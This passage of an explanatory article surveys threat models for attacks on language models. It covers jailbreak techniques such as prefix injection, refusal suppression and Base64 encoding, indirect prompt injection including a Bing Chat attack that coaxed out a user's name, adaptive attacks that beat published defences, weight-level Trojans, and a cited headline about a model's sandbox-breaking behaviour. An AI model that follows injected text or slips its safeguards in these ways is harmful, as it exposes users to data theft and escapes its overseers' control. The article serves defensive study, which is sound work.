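# Threat models for prompt-based attacks on language models, and whether models can resist distillation, fine-tuning and editing

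## How a language model is reached, copied and changed

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Chatbots, coding assistants and a growing range of office software run on these models. Developers spend heavily to train them, then train them further to decline harmful requests, and attackers target both the models and their refusals. A user may word a request so that the model produces what its developer trained it to refuse (a jailbreak). An outsider may plant instructions in a web page or e-mail that the model will later read for someone else (indirect prompt injection). A competitor may collect a model's answers and train a cheaper imitation on them, and anyone who has the model's files can try to remove the refusals with further training.

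In September 2025, *Breaking to Build* (Hill, Parla and colleagues, 2025) surveyed attacks that work through the text a model reads. It concluded that developers need "un-distillable", "un-finetunable" and "un-editable" models, with built-in resistance to unauthorised copying, retraining and editing. That December, the *Lock-LLM Workshop* (2025), a one-day meeting at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, took up the same goals and added resistance to compression and unauthorised use. Whether a model can have these properties depends a good deal on how the attacker reaches it and what counts as resistance.

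### From prompt to answer

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token, a word or part of a word, that might come next. The university textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives the example "So long and thanks for", after which an illustrative model assigns "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. The software picks one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text, until the model produces a token that marks the end of the answer. A chatbot's entire output is generated this way, including its refusals.

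A model's weights are the numbers that determine the probabilities. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion of them, and the largest current models have more than a trillion. Training sets their values. In pretraining, the first and longest stage, the model predicts each next token in an enormous body of text. The usual measure of error is the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. In the example, the loss is 0.82 if the right word is "all" and 2.53 if it is "that". Gradient descent then calculates which direction of change in each weight would lower the loss, and moves the weight a small step in that direction.

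The context window is the amount of text a model can take into account at once, now hundreds of thousands of tokens or more. A user's message fills only part of it. The company running the application usually puts a hidden system prompt first to set the model's role and rules. Earlier turns of the conversation come next. If the model works as an agent, meaning that it can call other programs, the context also includes the search results and files those programs return. Markers separate the parts, but the markers are tokens too, and the network processes everything as one sequence, with no separate channel for instructions. Only training inclines the model to follow the system prompt and to treat a retrieved web page as information rather than instructions. Prompt injection exploits this reliance on training.

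Models learn to refuse in later stages of training. In instruction tuning, developers train the model on many requests paired with good responses, including harmful requests paired with polite refusals. In preference alignment, they supply two responses to the same request, one chosen and one rejected, and training makes the chosen one more probable. A refusal is therefore a likely continuation that the model has learned from examples. Neither stage deletes the knowledge behind the refused answer, and the model may be unlikely to refuse a request that looks unlike the training examples.

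Prompting does not change a model's weights. Jurafsky and Martin point out that a model loses whatever it learns from a conversation when the conversation ends. A jailbreak therefore works only while its text is in the model's context, whereas a change to the weights affects every later conversation with that copy of the model.

### Three levels of access

Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download (open-weight models). Others keep the weights on their own machines and sell access to the models' outputs (hosted models). Some of these developers also sell fine-tuning on a customer's examples.

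| Level of access | What the outsider handles | What an attacker can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Text queries to a hosted model | Prompts in, answers out | Attempt jailbreaks, extract the system prompt, collect answers to train an imitation |
| A provider's fine-tuning service | Training examples in, answers from the customised model out | All of the above, and use the examples to wear down refusals or plant hidden behaviour |
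| Downloaded weights | The whole model, on the attacker's own hardware | Read, retrain or edit anything, with no provider watching and no way for the developer to recall the copy |

The top row combines attackers who see only the final text with attackers who also receive the model's token probabilities. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) treats these as separate cases. The probabilities help an attacker because they show whether a failed attempt came close. They also give someone training an imitation of the model more information per answer.

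In the middle row, the attacker changes the weights without seeing them, so *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, lists this case separately from direct access to the parameters. The provider still holds the model and can inspect the uploaded data or switch off the fine-tuned model. OpenAI announced on 7 May 2026 that customers will no longer be able to create self-serve fine-tuning jobs after 6 January 2027. According to the notice as a customer quoted it in the developer-forum thread *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*, models that customers have already fine-tuned will run until OpenAI retires their base model.

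Even jailbreaking is easier for an attacker who has the model's weights. An attacker limited to text has to search through combinations of words, and a small change of wording can have unpredictable effects. Someone with the weights can directly adjust the vectors (lists of numbers) that represent the words in the network, using the gradient as a guide. Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models*, tried this on Llama 2 7B Chat, a small open-weight model of that year. The model began to comply with every harmful request in the test set, after fewer than nine passes through the network on average. A model can begin to comply without giving a usable answer, and some of the outputs degenerated into repetition. Still, the method was orders of magnitude faster than the word-by-word searches of the time.

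### Copying a model and changing one

Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. It is a routine technique when a company shrinks its own large model into a cheaper one, and the complaint is about doing it to somebody else's. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models*, describe the unauthorised version in three steps: write prompts that cover the abilities wanted, record the teacher's answers, and train the student on the pairs. With cross-entropy as the measure of error, the student's weights θ are those that minimise

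$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{(x,\,y)} \sum_{t} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x,\, y_{<t}), \qquad y = T(x).$$

Here x is a prompt, T(x) is the teacher's answer to it, y_t is the token at position t of that answer, and p_θ is the probability the student assigns to that token given the prompt and the answer so far. This is the ordinary training loss with the teacher's text instead of human text. If the provider also returns probabilities, the imitator can train the student to match the teacher's whole distribution at each position instead of only the sampled token. The formula does not use the teacher's weights, so the imitator needs only the kind of text that every customer receives, from as many queries as they can afford.

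Fine-tuning continues the training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples. Each step has the form

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\, \nabla_\theta L(\theta),$$

where L is the loss on the new examples, ∇L is its gradient, and η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. The arithmetic is the same whether the examples teach medical vocabulary or compliance with dangerous requests, and that is a large part of the difficulty in blocking one and allowing the other.

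Fine-tuning, as Jurafsky and Martin's chapter *Large Language Models* uses the term, can update all of a model's weights, some of them, or only a few newly added ones. *LoRA Without Regret*, a study by the AI company Thinking Machines, estimates that updating all the weights usually takes about ten times as many accelerator chips as running the model. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), the Thinking Machines study's subject, needs less hardware. It freezes each original weight matrix W and trains a small correction to it, W′ = W + γBA, where γ is a fixed scaling factor. If W has m rows and n columns, then B is m by r and A is r by n, with r far smaller than either m or n. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) describes this method in slightly different notation. For a square matrix with 4,096 rows and r = 16, the correction holds about 131,000 numbers, less than one per cent of the 16.8 million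 in the original.

Thinking Machines found that this thin correction matches full fine-tuning on the small and medium-sized datasets typical of this stage, and falls behind only when the data exceed what the added matrices can store. In reinforcement learning, where the model gets a reward for right answers instead of a text to imitate, even r = 1 was enough, which is about 3 million trainable numbers on an 8-billion-parameter model. These experiments covered ordinary instruction-following and mathematics, not the removal of safeguards, but they show that serious retraining needs little more hardware than running the model.

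Knowledge editing is narrower still, because the editor makes a small change to the weights to alter one fact or behaviour, such as which city the model names as a company's headquarters, while trying to leave the rest alone. A developer might use it to correct an outdated fact, or a saboteur to insert a false claim.

Each of the survey's three goals corresponds to one of these three operations. An un-distillable model would resist unauthorised copying through its outputs, an un-finetunable model would resist unauthorised further training, and an un-editable model would resist unauthorised targeted changes to what it stores. Prompts can elicit the outputs used to copy a model, but they cannot fine-tune or edit it because they don't change its weights. Connecting prompt-based attacks to un-finetunable and un-editable models therefore requires a separate argument. Any claim that a model resists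 one of these operations must also specify the attacker.

### Saying who the attacker is

A threat model specifies what the attacker wants, what they can access, what they know and what resources they have.

*Just Ask* (2026), a study of how easily outsiders can recover hidden system prompts, uses a simple threat model. The attacker wants the content of the system prompt, in substance if not word for word. They can reach the model only through an ordinary text chat interface. They know that they are talking to a language model, but nothing about its prompt, architecture or defences. They can send many queries, within the provider's rate limits and their own budget. Because the attacker has no original to compare the result with, the study tests for consistency. Repeated attempts by one method must give stable text, and different methods must agree in meaning. Passing both tests is decent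 evidence that the recovered prompt is real, though a model that made up the same plausible prompt every time would also pass.

Small changes to a threat model can overturn a result. In 2023 Kumar and colleagues published a defence with a mathematical guarantee. It assumed that the attacker appends a disruptive string to an instruction that is recognisably harmful by itself, so it checked every substring of the input for such an instruction. Schwinn and colleagues let the attacker alter the instruction too, which the guarantee did not cover, and produced an attack that the check missed. They conclude that evaluators should constrain the attacker as little as possible, because defences that fit a narrow threat model tend to fail against a less constrained attacker.

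A threat model should also specify carefully what the attacker knows. For fine-tuning, *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* distinguishes between knowledge of the task and its data, knowledge of the victim's training settings, and knowledge of the defences. An attacker who fine-tunes their own downloaded copy of a model chooses the data and the settings, so only the defence can be hidden from them. Security engineers have long advised against relying on a defence staying secret.

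### Measuring attacks and defences

An adaptive attacker knows the defence and adjusts to it. Nasr and colleagues used adaptive attacks to test twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, usually against a fixed list of old attacks or a generic search with a small computing budget. Attacks tuned to each defence succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the twelve. For two defences that reword or rearrange the prompt, the attack success rate rose from as low as 1 per cent to above 95 per cent.

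The researchers deliberately gave the study's attackers ample computing power because they were testing whether a defence could be broken, not what resources that would take. The study therefore offers little evidence about casual attackers with only ten minutes to spend, and the researchers acknowledge that filters stop unsophisticated attempts. But an adaptive attacker is the right test of a claim that a model is inherently resistant.

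Attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the attack gets the output it seeks, and each term in that definition leaves room for choice. Somebody has to judge the output. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026), a comparison across seven models, counts an answer as a success if an automated judge labels it harmful or partially so. Counting only fully harmful answers could lower the rate, and could never raise it. Its figures rest on 50 attempts for each pairing of a model with a family of attacks, so a measured rate of 50 per cent carries a margin of error of about 14 points either way. The number of tries matters too. An attack that works 2 per cent of the time sounds negligible, but a hundred independent tries would succeed at least once with a probability of 87 per cent. (Real tries are rarely independent, so this is only a guide.)

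A natural measure of copying is how close the student's benchmark scores come to the teacher's, and a natural measure of retraining is how much of the refused behaviour returns after a given amount of further training.

Utility is how well the model still does its legitimate work, usually measured by a benchmark score. Anyone evaluating a defence has to report utility alongside the success rate of attacks, because it is easy to make either number look good alone. A model that refuses every request has an attack success rate of zero, but it also has no utility. Less extreme defences can lose utility too. Many of the injected instructions that got past the filters in Nasr and colleagues' tests read like routine office notices, and a filter strict enough to catch them would also have blocked much real office correspondence.

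## How a 2025 survey sorts prompt-based attacks

Hill and colleagues sort about thirty techniques into four groups: input manipulation and injection, semantic and knowledge-based manipulation, integration and model-level exploits, and output exploitation with automated attacks. They ran no experiments, and they give most techniques a sentence or two and a citation, so the evidence is in the cited papers. One of these, from 2023, matters most because it tries to explain why jailbreaks work.

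### The four groups

Input manipulation and injection covers hostile text in a model's input, which exploits the lack of a separate channel for instructions. In a direct attack, the attacker types the text into the application, for example to give the model a fictional role or tell it to disregard its earlier instructions. In an indirect attack, the attacker plants the text in something the model will read, even an image's metadata. The main example is HOUYI, which Liu and colleagues modelled on SQL injection, in which a visitor types database commands into a website's form and the site runs them. They tried HOUYI on 36 real applications without access to the models' internals, and Hill and colleagues credit it with high accuracy.

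Semantic and knowledge-based manipulation targets the information a model reasons from. When a model works step by step, each step builds on the earlier text, so an early falsehood can affect the conclusion. Xu and colleagues, whom the survey cites, supplied a false answer before the model began reasoning and found that this could derail the whole chain of reasoning. The reader then gets a wrong answer with plausible reasoning. Data poisoning corrupts a training set or the documents an application retrieves. Qiang and colleagues used gradients to guide changes to 1 per cent of the examples in an instruction-tuning set, which caused a significant drop in performance.

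The group headed "integration and model-level exploits" begins with ten common prompt techniques, including misspelling, translation and splitting a request into innocent-looking parts, although the heading suggests attacks on plugins and tools. These techniques mostly exploit gaps in safety training and keyword filters. The rest of the group is Trojans, hidden changes that make a model misbehave when triggered. They succeed when nobody checks that the running model matches the one the developer released. Lou and colleagues flipped a small number of bits in the stored weights. Wang and Shu instead added vectors to the model's activations, the intermediate numbers a network computes as it processes text, without changing the weights.

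Output exploitation depends on people trusting fluent text and on the model having memorised some of its training data. Attackers write prompts that produce confident falsehoods, biased answers or leaked personal details. In one study the survey cites, Lee and Seong found that the success of a jailbreak varied with the demographic keywords in it. The survey puts automated attacks in the same group, though they exploit the low price of queries, which lets a program try many prompts. Wang and colleagues trained such a program by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for each prompt that worked.

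### Two causes of jailbreaks

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, proposed that safety training fails in two ways, which they called competing objectives and mismatched generalisation.

Competing objectives arise because developers train one model to predict text, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. An attacker looks for a prompt on which refusing would conflict with the other two objectives. Suppose a developer has trained a model never to reveal a soup recipe. A user asks for the recipe and adds that the answer must open with a sentence of cheerful agreement. The model complies with the instruction about the opening because it is harmless, and training penalises the model for refusing harmless instructions. A refusal is then a very improbable continuation, so the model goes on to give the recipe. This technique is called prefix injection. In a related technique,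 refusal suppression, the user forbids common refusal phrases, which makes the model more likely to begin an answer, and it tends to finish an answer it has begun.

The conflict is visible in the training objective. InstructGPT, the OpenAI method on which GPT-4's training built, maximises roughly

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta \,\|\, p_0\big) \;+\; \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log p_\theta(z)\big].$$

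Here r(x, y) is a learned score for the answer y to the prompt x, and it includes any preference for refusing harmful requests. The second term penalises the model for drifting from p₀, the model before this stage. The third rewards it for predicting ordinary pretraining text z, and β and γ weight these two terms. The second and third terms therefore favour likely continuations, whatever the subject. Wei and colleagues infer that a larger model or more data would not remove the trade-off.

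Mismatched generalisation occurs because safety training covers a much narrower range of text than pretraining, so a model can handle kinds of input for which it was never trained to refuse. For example, large models learn from web text to read Base64, a standard way of writing data as a string of letters and digits. Such a model can understand a request for the soup recipe in Base64, but the request looks nothing like those it learned to decline. Morse code, an uncommon language or a word broken into fragments can have the same effect.

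To test the idea, Wei and colleagues ran 30 prompt types, including a plain control, on 32 harmful requests drawn from the developers' safety tests, and labelled the answers by hand. When the requests were encoded in Base64, GPT-4 gave on-topic answers to 34 per cent of them and Claude v1.3 to 38 per cent. The smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo usually could not understand the encoded text, so in this case models became vulnerable to the attack as they became able to read Base64.

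The evidence for competing objectives is more uneven. Prefix injection worked on seven of 32 requests to GPT-4 (22 per cent), and on two (6 per cent) when the required opening was only "Hello!". Neither version worked on Claude v1.3. Refusal suppression gives a cleaner comparison, since it worked on eight of the 32 requests to GPT-4 and on none when the researchers reversed the rules. Combinations did far better than single techniques, and the best one succeeded on 94 per cent of requests to GPT-4. An attacker free to pick the best method for each request would have succeeded on all 32 with either model. Claude resisted every role-play prompt, apparently because Anthropic had trained it to, but other techniques still worked on it. Wei and colleagues could not inspect the training of either model, and they describe their confirmation as indirect.

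Later researchers have mostly refined this account. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) extends it by examining which domains of language a model's training covered. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) tests mismatched generalisation with compound attacks, which combine techniques that a model resists individually.

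### Where the scheme breaks down

Hill and colleagues list competing objectives and mismatched generalisation as direct injection techniques, alongside role play and repeated instructions. But the first two are causes, and role play is an instance of one of them. Mixing causes with techniques accounts for much of the survey's duplication. The table reassigns the main entries. Wei and colleagues themselves discuss role play, fixed openings, encoding, translation and splitting, and the other assignments extend their reasoning.

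| Technique | Where the survey lists it | What it exploits |
|---|---|---|
| Role play, repeated instructions | Direct injection | Competing objectives |
| Fixed openings, bans on refusal phrases | Direct injection; common techniques | Competing objectives |
| Examples of the unwanted behaviour (few-shot prompting) | Direct injection; common techniques | Probably competing objectives, since the model continues a pattern |
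| Encoding | Direct injection; indirect injection; common techniques | Mismatched generalisation |
| Translation, splitting, misspelling | Common techniques | Mismatched generalisation, or a gap in a keyword filter |
| Fake markup and separators, orders to ignore earlier text | Direct injection; common techniques | Confusion about who is speaking |
| Poisoned training data, flipped bits, injected vectors | Data poisoning; Trojans | Access to the model or its training |

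The survey lists encoding under three headings and few-shot prompting under two. It also sorts studies loosely. It defines jailbreaking as trial and error, but the paper it cites for this, by Zou and colleagues, uses an automated search. According to Nasr and colleagues, that search takes 500 steps of 512 queries each to find a string of 20 tokens. The survey also gives red teaming its own entry, although red teaming is a way of testing a model and may use any technique on the list.

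The bottom row of the table is a more serious problem because flipping a bit in the weights or adding a vector to the activations requires access to the machine that runs the model. Hill and colleagues acknowledge this difference by contrasting Trojans with "prompt-level attacks", yet they include Trojans in a survey of prompt-based attacks. Poisoned training data also changes the weights, whereas a poisoned document in a search index is ordinary indirect injection. The distinction matters because the survey's call for un-finetunable models rests largely on poisoning and Trojans. Hill and colleagues also cite indirect injection as a reason to want un-editable models, but a hostile web page doesn't edit the model that reads it.

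Wei and colleagues' two causes do not fully explain indirect injection either. In their threat model, the attacker is the user. In indirect injection, the model would often be right to follow the injected instruction, such as a request to delete a file, if its user had written it. The model's mistake is attributing the instruction to the wrong person. Nasr and colleagues found that the injected text impersonated the system prompt in most of the attacks that beat one training-based defence. On his blog, Willison (2026) quotes a prediction that defending against injection will stay a "perpetual whack-a-mole game" unless models come to genuinely perceive roles.

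The survey is still useful as an inventory. It brings together misspellings, poisoned documents and hardware-level tampering, which different specialists tend to study separately. It also breaks down indirect injection by delivery method, which gives developers a list of places to check. Sorting attacks by access and goal would remove most of the overlaps. Hill and colleagues concluded that filters and guardrails had weakened some direct attacks on the leading models, and that attackers were moving towards integrations and reasoning. Tests from 2026 confirm the first conclusion and give some support to the second.

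### Jailbreaks against current models

The fixed tricks have almost stopped working on the best models. Franco (2026) tested three Anthropic models on 7,826 harmful requests in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*. An uncensored open-weight model wrote or rewrote the prompts. An attempt counted as a success only if at least four of five judge models, each from a different company, rated the answer harmful.

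| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed tricks (encoding, splitting, few-shot, stock role play) | 0.17% | 0.04% | not tested |
| One persuasive rewording, with no feedback | 3.0% | 0.4% | 7.6% |
| Tree search that adapts to the model's replies | 8.5% | 5.0% | 8.8% |

In 2023, Wei and colleagues found that Base64 alone succeeded on about a third of requests. The comparison is rough because they used different requests and counted any on-topic answer as a success. But in the campaigns for which Franco reports the figure, the judges rejected at most about five-sixths of the apparent successes, so a stricter standard could hardly explain a drop this large.

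Of the two causes, gaps in coverage seem to have become less of a problem over time. Developers can close them by training on more kinds of input, and evidently have for the well-known encodings. Attackers can still succeed by presenting a request as research, fiction or professional training, so that helping looks like the right thing to do. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* classes such framings under competing objectives. Franco also found that some answers opened with a refusal but then supplied the harmful content anyway, for instance as a list of tactics to watch out for, so a reviewer who read only the first line would have recorded a successful defence.

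Newer models were not reliably safer. Fable 5.1 did worse than Fable 5 against both attacks it faced, although under tree search it had about half as many failures on child-safety requests. Part of the overall gap arises because Fable 5 gave no reply to 44 per cent of the attempts, and an empty reply cannot be harmful. Among the attempts that drew a reply, tree search succeeded 9.7 per cent of the time against Fable 5 and 12.1 per cent against Fable 5.1. The gap for persuasion stayed wide, with success rates of 0.7 per cent against Fable 5 and 9.5 per cent against Fable 5.1. Franco used a newer attacking model for Fable 5.1, so the direction of that difference is more reliable than its size. The three models also failed on largely different subjects, Opus 4.8 on technical requests such as exploit development and Fable 5.1 on psychological manipulation. This fits poorly with Hill and colleagues'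 claim that attacks transfer readily because the major models have so much in common.

Franco's rates are probably a lower bound for the bare models, because the automated scorer could miss successes and no human attacker took part. In a contest that Nasr and colleagues ran with more than 500 participants, the humans collectively broke every case in a subset of defences and scenarios, while automated search broke 69 per cent. Deployed products add filters and monitoring, which would lower real-world rates.

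Skilled testers can still bypass models' safeguards, but it takes them longer. The UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests models, measures how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak, one that works across many harmful requests. That time rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, roughly a 40-fold increase, according to the UK government's December 2025 announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. The testers found a way round the safeguards of every system they tried. In February 2026 the institute introduced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, which may shorten the search again. Its experts later found a universal jailbreak for the cyber safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious query OpenAI had supplied, according to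 Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

Developers have kept making models more resistant to jailbreaks since then. On OpenAI's own cyber jailbreak tests, GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5 per cent of requests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Models can also become more resistant without refusing more legitimate work. In early testing, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 blocked about 55 per cent fewer requests than Fable 5.1, and the company says its safeguards are just as robust, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

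### Prompt injection against current models

The measured success rate of prompt injection depends heavily on who is attacking. Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist injected instructions, let through 2 per cent of a benchmark's fixed attacks and 96 per cent of those that Nasr and colleagues adapted to it. MELON, another defence, runs the model a second time with the user's request replaced by a dummy task. If the model takes the same actions again, they must have come from injected text. Nasr and colleagues' search beat MELON 76 per cent of the time when the attacker did not know how the defence worked. Once the attacker knew, the search found instructions that took effect only in the real run, and the rate rose to 95 per cent.

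Those were research defences, but VentureBeat also reported figures for a commercial model, Claude Opus 4.6, from its February 2026 system card (a developer's published test report). In a constrained coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded. When the model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time, and the chance of at least one success within 200 attempts was 78.6 per cent. If every attempt had an independent 17.8 per cent chance, at least one success in 200 would have been nearly certain, so some scenarios must have been much harder to break than others.

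Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, from September, allows a closer comparison. The security firm Gray Swan chose 1,804 injection attacks from its public competitions that had worked on several models. An attacker with 15 tries from this fixed set succeeded 1.0 per cent of the time against Fable 5.1. Among other developers' models, the lowest success rate was 9.2 per cent, and most were between 24 and 53 per cent.

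Gray Swan also built an automated attacker and trained it on the same 40 coding scenarios used in the test. With 200 tries at each scenario, the strongest version succeeded against Fable 5.1 at least once in 38 of the 40 scenarios, and in 57 per cent of all tries. Detectors that scan incoming text for injected instructions cut the success rate to 13 per cent of tries, but the attacker still succeeded at least once in 36 scenarios. Against Opus 5, an earlier version of the attacker succeeded in 2.7 per cent of tries, and the stronger version succeeded in 91 per cent. Anthropic considers this threat model highly permissive, because a real attacker would not know the exact deployment and would risk detection with each failed try.

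Every successful attack in the Fable 5.1 test went through an older model, Opus 4.8, to which Anthropic's filter for dangerous cyber requests had diverted about 64 per cent of the traffic. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful injection. This does not prove that Fable 5.1 would have withstood the diverted requests, which may have contained the stronger attacks. The filter's effect does show that a safeguard against one kind of misuse can expose users to another.

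Anthropic's best result was in web browsing. With all safeguards on, including a check on the actions the model is about to take, no attack succeeded against Fable 5.1 in any of 110 scenarios. Without the safeguards, attacks succeeded in ten. However, the attacks had been developed against the older Opus 4.7, and nobody had adapted them to Fable 5.1 or to the safeguards.

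## Sorting attacks by who writes the text and what they can reach

A list of techniques, such as Hill and colleagues' four groups, shows developers how attackers word their prompts. It is less useful for judging how dangerous a given prompt is, because that depends on the product. Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, observe that the same string can be harmless in an isolated chatbot and dangerous in an agent that can write to a database. Wordings also go out of date quickly, as the fixed tricks of 2023 did. Other researchers therefore sort attacks by features that change more slowly: what the attacker can reach, which stage of development they interfere with, what damage they do and what they want.

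### What each scheme helps a defender decide

Natanzi and Tang describe seven attackers by their access: an ordinary user typing prompts, a persistent user who sends many queries and learns from the replies, someone who controls a web page or e-mail that the model may read, someone who can influence the training data, someone who supplies fine-tuning examples or adapters (small add-on sets of weights), a supplier who tampers with the files a model ships in, and an insider. They list suitable defences for each attacker, so a company can see what protection it would be paying for. Rate limits, for instance, slow down the persistent user but don't stop an attacker whose web page the model needs to read only once. Attackers can also change roles. A person might begin as an ordinary user, plant instructions on a public page, wait for an agent to retrieve them, and use the agent's behaviour to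 gain further access.

*Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)* (Verma, Krishna and colleagues, 2025) sorts attacks by where they enter the process of building and running a model. The five entry points are the application's input box, the programming interface, the data placed in the context, the model's internals and the training process. This helps a company assign testers, because journalists or lawyers with no technical training can try jailbreaks through the input box, while testing through the programming interface requires people who can write code.

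Verma and colleagues classify each attack by the most access it needs at any point, including preparation. If an attacker uses a model's internals to search for a prompt and then types the result into a chat box, the attack counts as needing deep access. This helps estimate who could mount an attack, but it obscures whether the attack changes the model's weights, which is what matters for judging un-finetunable and un-editable models. For example, they group such prompt searches with poisoned training data, although the searches don't change the weights. The attack that Schwinn and colleagues ran on Llama 2 also needed access to the weights but didn't change them.

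Security engineers have long sorted attacks by whether they damage confidentiality (only authorised people can read something), integrity (it stays accurate and complete) or availability (it works when needed). *A Security Risk Taxonomy for Prompt-Based Interaction With Large Language Models* (Derner, Batistič and colleagues, 2024) combines these three properties with the attack's target, which may be the user, the model or a third party. For example, if an attacker intercepts a lawyer's request for precedents and changes it into a request for fictional cases, the attack damages integrity and its target is the user. Padding the request until the answer is too long to use would damage availability instead. Sorting attacks this way helps an organisation decide which loss to guard against first. A hospital that relies on a model in emergencies may worry most about an outage, and a law firm about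 a leak.

Jailbreaks fit the three traditional properties poorly. A user who obtains dangerous instructions has not read anyone's private files or interrupted the service, and the answer may be accurate. Verma and colleagues nevertheless count jailbreaks as integrity attacks. The current edition of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, adds misuse as a separate category. Natanzi and Tang add five objectives, including "agency control", or keeping an agent within its user's intentions and permissions.

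The NIST taxonomy classifies attacks by the attacker's goals and by which of four capabilities they require: control of training data, the ability to send queries, control of resources that the model will read, and control of the model itself. One technique can serve several goals. Indirect injection, for example, can disrupt a service, corrupt its answers or leak private data. Defenders can rule out the capabilities that no outsider has in their product and concentrate on the rest. If a hosted chatbot reads no outside documents and offers no fine-tuning, an outsider can do little except send queries or try to get bad data into the next round of training.

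OWASP (2026), an open community of security specialists, maintains a ranked list of ten risks for applications built on language models, which can help a company with a limited budget decide what to fix first. For the 2026 edition, it tested its experts' ranking against thousands of real incidents. According to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, prompt injection is still first, disclosure of sensitive information is second, and excessive agency (more permissions or autonomy than the job needs) is third. Michael Bargury of Zenity, a security company that supports the project, said the experts' ranking matched the incident record most clearly on excessive agency.

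None of the ten headings mentions copying a model, and only "supply chain" and "data and model poisoning" clearly concern changes to the weights. This is probably because the list is for companies that build on models, and a company that rents a model loses little when somebody copies it.

### When the user is the victim

In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker, and the provider tries to enforce its rules on that user. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Abdelnabi et al., 2023) introduced indirect prompt injection, in which someone other than the user prompts the model. The attacker may never open the application, and the harm falls on an innocent user.

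Greshake and colleagues demonstrated one attack on Bing Chat, Microsoft's search assistant at the time. The planted text told the model to get the user's real name without raising suspicion, but did not specify how. A researcher posing as the user asked about the next day's weather. The chatbot answered, asked about the user's plans, learned that the user was a journalist, and asked whether they wrote under a pen name. Once it had a name, it offered a link containing a code based on that name. Clicking the link would have sent the name to the attacker. Greshake and colleagues suggest that a government might use this method to identify journalists or whistle-blowers.

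Providers can throttle or ban an account that keeps sending jailbreaks, but this works badly against indirect injection because the account belongs to the victim. Filters on the chat box may also miss the attack. In tests by Greshake and colleagues, Bing Chat ended the session when a user typed a jailbreak, but a jailbreak in retrieved text succeeded. Against this attacker, Natanzi and Tang recommend labelling each passage with its source, keeping lists of approved sources, and giving the model only the permissions it needs.

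Planted instructions can also harm the provider and people other than the user. An instruction can give the model a long, pointless task, and enough of these could overload the provider's service. In a mock e-mail assistant that Greshake and colleagues built, an injected message made the model forward that message to everyone in the user's address book, whose own assistants might then read it. Typically, the provider and the user both want to stop the attack.

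### Seven attacks and three properties

The table below applies these distinctions to seven attacks. For the last column, we generously assume that each kind of resistance, whether to unauthorised copying, further training or targeted changes, is perfect.

| Attack | Who writes the text | Access needed | Goal | Property that would stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct jailbreak | The user | Text queries | Output that the model should refuse | None |
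| Indirect injection | A third party | Control of something the model will read | Mislead the user, steal their data or hijack their agent | None |
| System-prompt leak | Usually the user | Text queries | The application's hidden instructions | None |
| Training-data extraction | The user | Text queries, often many | Private or copyrighted text that the model memorised | None reliably |
| Bulk harvesting of ordinary answers | A customer, perhaps through many accounts | Text queries in volume | Material for training an imitation | Un-distillable |
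| Poisoned fine-tuning data | Whoever supplies the examples | A fine-tuning service, or influence over somebody's dataset | Weaker refusals or a hidden trigger | Un-finetunable, if the model can reject harmful lessons and still learn useful ones |
| Altered weights | Nobody needs to write any | Downloaded weights, or the machine that runs the model | Removed refusals, a false fact or a hidden trigger | Un-finetunable for retraining, un-editable for targeted changes |

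Prompts don't change a model's weights, so protecting the weights against change cannot stop a jailbreak or a prompt injection. Derner and colleagues define prompt-based attacks as ones that leave the weights unchanged, and they exclude training backdoors and direct edits from their taxonomy.

A leaked system prompt comes from the model's input, not its weights. Vassilev and colleagues cite a study in which a small, fixed set of queries recovered more than 60 per cent of hidden prompts for certain combinations of model and dataset. Natanzi and Tang point out that the harm depends on what the prompt contains, so leaking a password is much more harmful than leaking general advice about tone. According to SC Media, OWASP recommends assuming that outsiders can discover hidden instructions and keeping passwords and access tokens out of them.

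Training-data extraction is a harder case, because Hill and colleagues call preventing such leaks "central to creating Un-Distillable models". Zhao and colleagues also treat it as a form of model extraction, and define what the attacker recovers as

$$E(M) = \{\, d \in D_{\text{train}} : \exists\, p \in P \ \text{such that}\ \mathrm{sim}(M(p), d) > \tau \,\}.$$

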